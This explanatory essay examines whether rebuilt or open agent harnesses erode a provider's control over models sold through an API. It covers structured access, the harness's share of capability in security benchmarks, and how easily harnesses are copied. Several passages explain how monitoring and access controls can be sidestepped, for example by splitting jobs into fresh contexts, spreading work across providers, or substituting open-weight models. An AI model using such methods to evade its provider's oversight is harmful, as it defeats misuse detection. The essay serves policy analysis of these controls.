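# Whether rebuilt or open harnesses undermine a provider's control over a powerful model sold through an API

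## What is a harness, and what does a provider control when it sells a model through an API?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and keep the strongest ones on their own servers. They sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a request over the internet and receive the model's answer. A company that sells access this way is the model's provider. The customer never receives the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights). Anyone with that file and suitable hardware could run, copy and alter the model.

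A harness is a program that gives a model tools, selects the text it receives and calls it repeatedly until a job is finished. The model needs one for tasks such as repairing software because it only produces text. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, an essay on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the harness as ordinary computer code, typically with no AI in it. Anthropic, for example, calls its programming assistant Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Claude Code and OpenAI's counterpart, Codex, are first-party harnesses, meaning that the provider writes and ships them. Customers, competitors, academics and attackers can also write harnesses and connect them to the same API.

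Providers have long presented the API as a way to keep control of powerful models. How much control it leaves them depends on which machine performs each task. A good harness can add to what a model achieves, and providers do not write most of the harnesses that call their models.

### One bug, call by call

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into a harness, an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The underlying traffic looks much the same in most products. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, which Bolin helps build at OpenAI.

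The harness first assembles a request containing general instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, notes on which folders the harness may write to and on the current working directory, and, last, the programmer's sentence. OpenAI's server arranges these into a single prompt and puts a system message at the top, which carries more weight than anything below it. OpenAI controls the content of that message, while everything else in the prompt comes from the customer's side.

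Given this prompt, the model outputs a structured request to use the shell tool with the command that starts the test suite. Nothing has happened on the programmer's computer yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. The harness runs the command, adds the error messages to the end of the conversation and sends everything back. Over the next three calls, the model outputs requests to search for the relevant source file, read it and edit it, and the harness carries out each request, writing the edit to disk. On the fifth call, the model outputs a request to run the tests again. They pass, so the sixth call produces an ordinary message with no tool request, and the loop stops. A small bug takes about six model calls, but Bolin notes that a single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

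The harness stores the record of the job. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call, so OpenAI's server doesn't need to store it between calls. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also has to shorten the conversation when it nears that limit. If the harness drops the wrong material, the model will be missing information it needs for the task, however good it is.

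The provider also sees little of the tools. The model receives each tool's description and the text the tool returns, but never its code. If a customer describes a tool as a test runner, the provider cannot verify that from the exchange.

A harness doesn't require much code. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a 630-line Python harness for research on automated penetration testing, which means attacking a computer network, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The harness keeps a running plan, hands out one task at a time, runs the model's commands on a separate machine and logs the results.

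### Who runs which part

The division of labour depends on how a developer releases its model. The table compares a provider's own product, an API used with an outside harness (one written by someone other than the provider), and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Part | First-party product | API with an outside harness | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
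| Running the model | Provider | Provider | User |
| Writing the loop and selecting the context | Provider | Customer | User |
| Choosing the tools | Provider, with additions by the user | Customer | User |
| Running the tools | User's machine or provider's cloud | Customer, except for tools the provider hosts | User |
| Setting limits on actions | Provider writes them, user picks a setting | Customer | User |
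| Receiving every request | Provider | Provider | User |
| Cutting off access | Provider | Provider | Nobody |

The controls in the first column are weaker than they look. Claude Code lets the user choose among several permission modes, which range from asking before every file edit and shell command to having a classifier (a separate program that flags or blocks risky material) review most actions in the background. Codex is open source, so users can change its code. Even in the unmodified version, the sandbox, which limits what a command can access, covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Bolin writes that tools from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

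Some arrangements fall between the columns. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) begins with the bare API of 2023, for which customers built every harness themselves. Next came a kit for building on Claude Code's machinery, and then Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and the customer supplies the task, the tools and the guardrails. With Managed Agents, the provider regains much of what it gives up in the middle column, including a log of every model call, tool call and result. But customers choose Managed Agents for convenience, and Anthropic still sells the plain API.

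In the middle column, the provider keeps the weights, so a customer cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals except through whatever retraining service the provider offers. Every request passes through the provider's servers. The provider also controls the accounts, so it can vet customers, cap how much each may use and offer some of them more than others. It writes the terms of use and can change them, close an account or withdraw a model altogether.

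How much the provider can do with that last advantage depends partly on contracts. Text has to reach the server for the model to run on it, but a contract can limit whether the provider stores it afterwards. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but customers with special approval can keep their content out of those logs, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* set a minimum of 30 days for its strongest models from June 2026, on the ground that some forms of misuse are detectable only across many requests. Customers objected. By September, Anthropic had announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Customers without an exemption of that kind must still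 accept the 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Customers who buy through a reseller may also have to accept its terms. AWS's *Data retention* requires buyers on Amazon's cloud to agree to share data with the model's developer before they can use certain models.

The control a provider gives up is mostly over what happens on the customer's side. It no longer chooses the tools. For common operations such as running shell commands or editing files, Anthropic publishes tool formats on which it has trained Claude, and an outside harness can adopt them, but Anthropic also reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define themselves. The provider also doesn't set limits on actions. Happe and Cito call the harness the natural place for safety constraints because every exchange between the model and its surroundings passes through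 it, but they have in mind a researcher who wants such constraints, and an attacker who writes a harness will leave them out.

The provider also cannot see what happens outside the call, such as whether the network under test belongs to the customer or what the customer does with finished code. It can still see much of a job as it unfolds, because the model's requests for tools originate on the provider's servers and a harness must usually send back truthful results to get useful work from the model. But it may not see the whole job. The Cochise harness gives each task to a fresh copy of its executing component, with an empty history, so no single request from that component shows the full run. It does this to keep requests short and cheap and to stop errors in one task from spreading to the next. A harness can also divide the work among models from several companies, so that each company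 receives only its share.

### The early case for selling through an API

OpenAI argued from the start that an API was a form of control. In 2019 it had released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages, beginning with a small version because it feared misuse. Once the full weights were public, it could not withdraw them. It offered the far stronger GPT-3 through an API instead, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would pay for its research. Most firms could not easily run such large and expensive models themselves, so an API would let smaller businesses use them. The company could also respond to misuse more easily. Because it could not predict how people would use the model, it wanted to be able to adjust access if harm appeared.

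In 2020, OpenAI had more control over customers' software than the middle column of the table suggests. It admitted customers through a private beta and reviewed each application before it could go live. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, who its end users were and how its makers planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI regarded open-ended applications as especially prone to abuse and preferred products with a human in the loop, filters on the output or a narrow range of topics. A modern harness with a shell tool is about as open-ended as an application can be, because it can run any command the model produces.

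Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this practice into a general theory. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, in which the user can use the system but does not get the information needed to recreate it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It involves two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and a developer can build them into the model or into the procedures around it, such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building a copy.

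The argument for hosting a model is that it avoids two problems with sharing information about a dual-use technology. The first is that the information can't be limited to good uses. The holder of a medical record can disclose some facts and withhold others, but Shevlane argues that no amount of information about a dual-use technology permits only the good uses, because users know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive output, which its makers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the whole system. The second problem is that people can pass information on, and nobody can take it back.

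Later events gave the argument some support. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using OpenAI's models. The company pointed out that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells API access, but the point about hardware is hard to dispute. The case shows that a provider can detect and stop some misuse, but the comment gives no figure for how much goes undetected.

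Agent harnesses challenge a different part of Shevlane's theory because they widen what a model can do, which is largely why customers buy API access. Shevlane expected outside developers to build applications that would narrow what a model could do, such as a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics, and thought the provider could monitor prompts to spot an application that strayed beyond its promised scope.

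### Outside use and substitution

A provider that relies on the API can lose control in two ways. The first is outside use, in which somebody runs the provider's model in a harness the provider did not write. The second is substitution, in which somebody uses a better harness to get a different model to produce the result a restricted model would have given.

Cochise illustrates the difference between outside use and substitution because its users can swap the model inside it. When Happe and Cito ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, that was outside use, because Anthropic received every request and could have closed the account. If a user connects the same 630 lines of code to an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider receives anything. That would be substitution if the combination matched what a restricted model could do. Who wrote the harness doesn't determine which case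 applies, since users can point OpenAI's own Codex at any server that accepts requests in the same format, including one that runs another company's model.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Under outside use, the provider still controls the weights, the accounts and the flow of requests, and the dispute is over whether this is enough without control of the tools. None of these controls help against substitution, since the work never touches the provider's servers. Shevlane's reproduction controls do not help either. They guard against copying, for instance by capping queries so that a user cannot train an imitation on the model's answers, but somebody who substitutes does not need to copy the restricted model or even have an account with its provider. Schneier on Security reports that open-source programmers set out to make such a substitution in 2026, after Anthropic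 limited access to a model called Mythos because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Control also means two things, and arguments about harnesses often confuse them. Commercial control is power over who may build products on a model, at what price and in competition with whom. Control over misuse is power over what people do with the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, observe that keeping models behind online interfaces helps with both, making misuse easier to prevent and the models easier to sell. But something can threaten one kind of control without threatening the other. A rival programming tool that runs on Claude may draw subscribers away from Anthropic's Claude Code without endangering anyone, and a criminal who pays full price for the official product does not reduce the provider's revenue.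 So when a company cites safety for shutting out an outside harness, the claim needs checking against what that harness lets people do that the company's own does not. Shevlane raised a version of this problem in 2022, conceding that structured access concentrates power in developers who have a commercial interest in the outcome, and proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

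## How much of what a model can do comes from its harness?

An AI agent's test score, y(m,h), depends on both the model m and the harness h that runs it. The effect of replacing the model can depend on the harness, and vice versa. This matters to a provider because it determines whether outside use or substitution threatens its control more.

### Two invented examples

Take a weak model that anyone can download, a strong model that a provider keeps on its own servers, a basic harness and a good one. In this example, with invented scores out of 100, the good harness mostly helps the weak model:

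| | Basic harness | Good harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 |
| Strong model | 60 | 65 |

The strong model leads by 40 points in the basic harness and by 15 in the good one. Someone the provider has turned away can put the weak model in the good harness and score 50, which is not far below the strong model's 60 in the basic harness. On these numbers, outside use is a smaller concern than substitution, since an expert customer gets only five more points out of the strong model than a careless one does.

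Now suppose the good harness mostly helps the strong model:

| | Basic harness | Good harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 25 |
| Strong model | 60 | 90 |

With the good harness, the strong model's lead over the weak one grows from 40 points to 65. The weak model is therefore a poor replacement, and a provider that refuses to sell the strong one withholds something of value. Use of the strong model in outside harnesses becomes the larger worry, because a customer who brings the good harness to the API gets a score of 90. If the provider tested the model only in the basic harness before selling it, it based its decision on a score two thirds as high.

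Subtracting the weak model's gain from the strong model's summarises the pattern in one number, which is 5 − 30 = −25 where the harness favours the weak model and 30 − 5 = +25 where it favours the strong one. Unless that number is zero, the share of the capability that comes from the harness depends on whether the harness or the model changes first, and neither order is more correct. In the example that favours the weak model, going from the weak model in the basic harness to the strong model in the good one gains 45 points. The harness accounts for 30 of them if it changes first, but 5 if the model does.

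An experiment can still measure what a particular harness adds to a particular model on a particular job. But telling the two patterns apart requires testing at least two models with at least two harnesses in every combination, and several published experiments vary only the model or only the harness.

### Unknown flaws in a real application

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) provide one of the fuller sets of measurements in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They searched for security flaws in a working application, codenamed Conduit, that passes customers' requests to various language models. They started with DeepSec, an open-source scanner that picks out suspicious files by simple pattern matching, has a model examine them in batches, and then has the same model recheck its findings. A model from a different family reviewed new findings that survived, and a new finding counted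 only once a working demonstration had reproduced it. The flaws were unpublished when the scans ran, so the models could not have memorised them from public reports, although they may have seen the code in training.

The researchers ran 24 combinations of model and underlying harness twice each, all with the same detailed prompt, and confirmed 265 distinct root causes. The best combination found 160 of them over its two runs, and 38 turned up with only one model. These figures can't separate the model's effect from the harness's, because OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's ran in Claude Code's machinery, and most of the rest ran in a bare loop called mini-SWE-agent.

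A second experiment on the same application comes closer to measuring y(m,h). The researchers kept four models in their own underlying harnesses and varied what DeepSec sent them. The minimal prompt is a request for security vulnerabilities, a few lines long. The engineered prompt contains instructions to think like an attacker, a list of about 27 categories of flaw and guidance on ruling out false alarms. The researchers could also add program context, a machine-made map of which functions call each other and where outside data enters.

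Replacing the minimal prompt with the engineered prompt and program context raised the severity-weighted yield by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model; 36% for GLM-5.1, a mid-sized open-weight model; 20% for the inexpensive Composer-2.5; and 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The lower a model scored with the minimal prompt, the more it gained, so the result looks like the invented example in which the harness helps the weak model.

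The percentages make the decline in gains look more gradual than it is. In weighted points, Gemma gained 46.5, GLM 42.5, Composer 50.5 and GPT-5.5 only 6. The first three gained about the same amount, and their percentages fall because each started from a higher base.

The comparison also changed the prompt and the context together. Galea Curmi and Wilde have results for the engineered prompt alone, so their effects can be separated. The table shows confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs and unweighted by severity.

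| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and program context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The engineered prompt, a few pages of instructions, helped all four models. Adding the program context, a computed map of the program, helped only Gemma. The other three did worse with it than with the prompt alone, and GLM-5.1 made almost 30 fewer findings.

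The GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 rows, with the two prompts as columns, form a two-by-two table of real results. GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 49.5 findings under one prompt to 15 under the other, which is close to the invented case that favours substitution. Some of GLM's gain may come from doing more work rather than better-directed work, since the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71. GLM's share of false or unresolved reports, which someone has to check, also rose from 13.3% to 28.4%.

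The flat result for GPT-5.5 is less reliable than it looks. Its yield with program context fell in one run and rose in the other. A different version of the program map, built with a simpler tool, raised the yield from 80 findings to 91, with a gain of 11 in both runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde had named their main version in advance and were right not to switch afterwards to whichever one did best. But the 2% result shows only that one kind of context failed to help GPT-5.5, not that no harness could. GPT-5.5 also still had flaws left to find, since the application had at least 265.

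The researchers also tried the program context on 21 files of C and C++ code, each with a known vulnerability. With it, Composer and GLM each found two more vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma each found one more. The effect is in the same direction, but with so few files there is no visible trend in the gains from weaker to stronger models.

### A harness that does the model's work

A harness can also raise a score without getting more out of the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities. They searched for the vulnerabilities with several copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a consumer laptop.

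The full harness combined the model with conventional security tools. Pattern-matching rules flagged suspicious code. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, started from inputs the researchers made by hand and added variations from the model. AddressSanitizer detected memory errors as they happened. This combination found all nine.

The researchers then switched off the pattern rules, the handmade inputs and the step that cleaned up the model's labels. The model found no flaws when they counted only crashes caused by its own inputs, and two when they counted source lines it had correctly pointed to. It named the right class of flaw for one of those two. Its proposed inputs included placeholder text and commands that broke off halfway.

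The breakdown by component suggests that the gap between 9 and 0 came mostly from the parts of the harness that work without the model, not from the harness multiplying what the model can do. The pattern rules and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the one find credited to the model duplicated something that a component without AI had already found. There is no measurement of the same harness without a model, which might have scored close to nine.

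The researchers had also developed the harness over five versions against these same nine bugs. Each time a version missed one, they could change a rule or an input until the next version caught it. A harness built that way contains information about the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on software whose flaws are still unknown. An early version even accidentally read the names of the flaws from comments in the source code and reported a perfect result.

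Riegler and colleagues accept that the 9 is partly a product of this tuning, but they argue that the gap is not, because no amount of work on the harness would make the unaided model find the bugs. That argument shows only that tuning did not affect the unaided model's score. Whatever tuning added to the 9, it also added to the gap between the two scores. If the same harness found three of nine fresh bugs, the gap would be three. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a score for the whole system can badly mislead anyone who credits it to the model. The researchers also argue that whoever assembles the harness should have a duty to assess the system, but they do not claim that systems matter more than models, having tested only one model.

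### Searching for a better harness automatically

Tuning is less of a problem when nobody knows the answers in advance. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, built AgentFlow, which searches automatically for better harnesses. It represents each harness as a small program that defines the agents and their connections. An outer loop proposes a change to that program based on records of which parts of the target the agents reached, what they did and which memory errors they caused.

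Alongside their own experiment, Riegler and colleagues discuss AgentFlow, which they say found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a production web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. AgentFlow used an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, so no provider could have monitored or stopped the search.

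The search used 192 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for seven days, or 32,256 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $65,000 to $97,000, excluding salaries. A company or a government can easily afford that, and an organised criminal group probably can too, but the search needed far more computing power than a consumer laptop has. It is also unclear how much of the success came from the final harness and how much from a week of attempts on a large cluster.

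A researcher's post on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, makes a similar claim on a smaller scale. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that a single open-source harness found new flaws when run with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1, and attributes the ability to the harness. Success with all three shows that the harness isn't tied to one company's model, but measuring what it adds would require running the same models without it.

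The AgentFlow paper also reports that publicly ranked harnesses running the same model scored from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. This fourfold spread is the largest figure in the debate, but it depends on how bad the worst harness is, and it can only grow as more people submit harnesses.

Other comparisons on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, show smaller spreads. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gathered results for 20 models that had each been tested in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6%, and for six of the models it was under 10%. In Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, an aggregator's list of published scores, AgentFlow ranks first with 84.3% and the tenth harness scored 65.6%. All ten ran a version of Claude Opus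 4. So a poor harness can sharply lower a strong model's score, but switching between competent harnesses changes it by perhaps 10 to 20 points.

The best harness also depends on the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2 results for every pairing of four models and four harnesses, with four attempts at each task. A harness called DeepAgents had the best average success rate with a DeepSeek model and the worst with Kimi-K2.7. Kimi averaged 30.6% in DeepAgents, 31.7% in OpenAI's Codex and 43.8% in a harness called Pi. Codex wasn't the best harness for the DeepSeek model either. Someone who plans to replace a restricted model can't count on that model's best harness to work equally well with the replacement.

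### Why the gain vanishes in one test and is large in another

Better harnesses can greatly help frontier models, meaning the strongest available, as well as weak ones. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% on its standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

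The two results are compatible, partly because the researchers changed different things. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the model extra facts about a program. GPT-5.5 could read the program's code, and a strong model can often work out such facts from it. ARC Prize changed how the harness handled the record of the job, and even a very capable model depends on what the harness keeps.

The models also started with different harnesses. Even with the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5, the strongest model, ran in Codex, a mature first-party harness, while Gemma and GLM-5.1 ran in the bare mini-SWE-agent loop. GPT-5.5 therefore had more support in the minimal condition, which left less for a better harness to add.

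The length of the job probably matters too. Suppose a job fails if any single step goes wrong, and the weak model gets a step wrong 5% of the time and the strong model 1% of the time. Suppose also that a better harness halves both error rates. If e is the error rate per step, the chance of finishing a job of n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ.

| | Weak model: before | Weak model: after | Strong model: before | Strong model: after |
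|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60% | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 8% | 37% | 61% |

On the short job, the weak model gains 18 points and the strong model 5. On the long job, the weak model gains about 7 and the strong model 24. The harness makes the same improvement in every case, and only the length of the job determines which of the two invented patterns appears. The numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice some mistakes and recover. But they suggest that substitution should be easiest on short jobs, such as examining one file for a flaw, and that good outside harnesses should matter most for strong models on long jobs, such as working through an entire network.

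Strong models may also make better use of the tools a harness offers. In one version of the Conduit experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde let the model query the program map instead of receiving it all at once. GPT-5.5 used the query tool in all 70 batches of files where it was available, while Gemma used it in only 6 of 64. However, GPT-5.5 found slightly fewer flaws with the query tool than with the minimal prompt.

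The Astra results show that a harness can add 37 points to a frontier model's score, but not how much the same harness would add to a weaker model's. The frontier result alone is enough to worry a provider. If a company tests its model only in a harness that handles context badly, it will underestimate the model, and a customer with a better harness will find that it can do more than the company's tests showed. Drawing out what a model can do with prompts, tools and a harness is called elicitation. Riegler and colleagues stress that any one attempt at it gives a lower bound, because somebody else may find a better way.

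### Harness, model and money on the same tasks

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from past vulnerabilities in open-source software. In its harder setting, an agent gets a project's code and no hint about what is wrong. It has to find a vulnerability, produce an input that triggers it, and write a fix that stops the crash without breaking the project's own tests. The researchers gave each agent 90 minutes and $10 of model use per task, though they sometimes lifted the spending limit.

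Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in two named harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands. The other results allow a comparison between changing the harness and changing the model or budget. All figures are success rates on the first 615 tasks.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands to Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5, $10 limit | 5.4% | 10.6% |
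| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | Claude Code, $10 limit | 10.6% | 19.2% |
| $10 limit to no spending limit | Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 19.2% | 34.1% |

Each change nearly doubled the success rate. The harness mattered about as much as moving up to Anthropic's larger model or giving that model a generous budget.

Shi and colleagues trace the harness effect to how each harness reads files. OpenHands tends to load whole files into the model's context, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines and reads only those. Claude Code also keeps a to-do list, which helps it explore systematically and avoid rereading files. OpenHands therefore uses up context and money faster and explores less before it hits a limit. A larger budget might narrow the gap, but the researchers did not test one for OpenHands. On an easier version of the task, the agent received the triggering input and the crash report and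 only had to write the fix. Sonnet succeeded 68.9% of the time in OpenHands and 77.4% in Claude Code. This 8.5-point gap is wider than the 5.2-point gap on the full task, but it amounts to an increase of only about an eighth in the success rate, whereas the rate nearly doubled on the full task.

One harness change has reported results for both a weaker and a stronger model. When an attempt failed, the researchers restarted the agent with an empty context, a summary of its earlier work and an explanation of why the result had not passed. Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 10.6% to 15.4%, and that of Opus 4.5, with no spending limit, rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. Opus gained more percentage points (7.1 against 4.8), although Sonnet's relative gain was larger (45% against 21%). The gain in percentage points is the better measure of how many more flaws an attacker would find.

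Newer models have raised the scores more than any of these changes. Running in Codex, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 20.7% of the original tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 65.9% of an enlarged set of 920 with the same harness and limits, though the different task sets make the comparison rough. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long security tasks on browser engines and the Linux kernel, allows a cleaner comparison. In Codex, GPT-5.4 solved 134 of its 344 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 201.

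On those same tasks, every agent built on a closed model solved more than 20%, while the open-weight models stayed below 10% on each target. That gap is much wider than the one Galea Curmi and Wilde found on Conduit, where GLM-5.1 with a good prompt came within 15 findings of GPT-5.5. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of work, since the model had to spot a flaw by reading code on Conduit, but in a browser engine it has to write a program that puts the engine in the exact state where the flaw appears, which takes far more steps.

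A harness would have had to multiply the scores of the open-weight models in *SEC-bench Pro* about sixfold to match GPT-5.5's 58.4%. The largest gain Galea Curmi and Wilde got from an engineered prompt was a little more than twofold, with GLM-5.1. Newer open-weight models may have done better since *SEC-bench Pro* appeared in May 2026, and the ten browser flaws AgentFlow found show that an open-weight model can succeed at such work with enough searching.

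## How quickly can outsiders rebuild a harness?

In early February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a product that browses the web, summarises what it finds and uses it to answer questions. About 24 hours later, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and code, published an open version, described in its *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025). The open version scored 55.15% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, tools and multi-step reasoning. OpenAI's product scored 67.36%, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*.

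The Hugging Face team copied the harness but not the model. Hugging Face's own announcement attributes the 55% to o1, which OpenAI sold through its API, so this was outside use. The Decoder reported instead that the copy relied on open language models. OpenAI's product ran on a version of o3 that the company had trained for web tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The team did not repeat that training, and OpenAI did not sell that version through its API at the time.

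The 12-point gap therefore reflects both a different model and a harness written in a day, and their effects can't be separated using the two scores alone. The team thought its browser tools needed work. Even so, the copy scored higher than Microsoft's agent system Magentic-One, which got 46%.

### Why copying is easy

A harness is ordinary code, and coding harnesses such as Claude Code run largely on the customer's computer. The customer can observe which files the program reads, which commands it runs and how it responds to errors. Imitating it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters. Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code well before its source became public, and Anthropic had sent a takedown notice in response, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

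Outsiders often don't need to reverse-engineer a harness, because OpenAI publishes the source code of its own client, Codex, and other companies and academics publish theirs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares the source code of Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, and maps all five onto a single reference architecture. They differ in details such as the number of tools. Codex has 23 and Gemini CLI has 34, while OpenHands starts with four and lets users connect more. But a newcomer can see which parts a working harness needs and read several implementations of each.

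Claude Code's source code became public by accident on 31 March 2026. (*Inside Claude Code* dates the faulty release to the day before.) Companies usually scramble the source of a closed program before shipping it, but version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code to the original. The Hacker News (2026) reported that users soon noticed the file, which exposed more than 512,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake caused by human error, not a security breach, and withdrew the release. By then developers had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub.

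Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. An early version of Claude Code had leaked similarly in February 2025. Competitors learned the most from the unfinished parts. The code contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working while its user is away.

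Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that one developer, Sigrid Jin, rebuilt Claude Code's core architecture in Python within hours, using an AI tool to direct the work, while Anthropic was sending takedown notices to sites that hosted the original. Jin writes in *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026) that he woke at 4 a.m. to the news and published his version before sunrise. Whether such a rewrite infringes Anthropic's copyright is unsettled, and the project's enormous popularity doesn't show that it worked as well as Claude Code. But the episode suggests that copying a harness now takes little human labour, since coding agents can do much of the work.

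Security harnesses are available on the same terms. Vercel Labs publishes the code and engineered prompt for DeepSec, the scanner behind the Conduit experiment. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran their version of the pipeline on other open-source projects, and some of the resulting reports received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities. Cochise and logs of its runs are also public. Anyone can download a harness of this sort, so rebuilding one takes almost no time.

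### Stronger models need simpler harnesses

The amount of code worth copying may also be shrinking. Happe and Cito observe that, in research on automated penetration testing, elaborate early harnesses gave way to simpler ones paired with more capable models. The core of Cochise is 630 lines. By their count, the cores of two rivals, Incalmo and cAI, are 4,902 and 9,100 lines. PentestGPT's is 1,822 lines, not counting Claude Code, on which it runs.

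With this small harness, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains (centrally managed groups of Windows computers) of a practice network in three of five runs. Gemini cost an average of $1.75 an hour, and Opus cost $21.35. So 630 lines are enough for that network, which Happe and Cito liken to the badly maintained network of a small company. Larger harnesses may still add something, because Happe and Cito compared them with this one only by length.

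In pilot runs on the same network, however, the even simpler mini-SWE-agent broke in but did not go on to a multi-stage compromise. Happe and Cito treat this as an observation about one model and one harness at one time, and they expect the harness needed to become simpler still.

The evidence from ordinary programming is stronger. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single shell tool and never shortens the conversation. The study also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lack. Without it, a difference in score between two harnesses could be ordinary variation between runs.

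Switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. A large advantage for Claude Code should have appeared with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, but on the hard tasks Opus passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the 391 easier tasks that Opus finished in all three harnesses, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which Liu and Han do not count as significant.

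*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With its simple single-agent harness, which was not tuned for particular tasks, models matched or exceeded the scores in their makers' documentation in 61 of 66 cases, allowing for statistical error.

These results seem to conflict with the CyberGym-E2E experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly twice as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands. That experiment's spending limit probably explains part of the difference by penalising the more wasteful harness. Liu and Han limited the number of steps instead, so waste affected cost more than performance. For one model, the cost was three to four times as high in one harness as in another.

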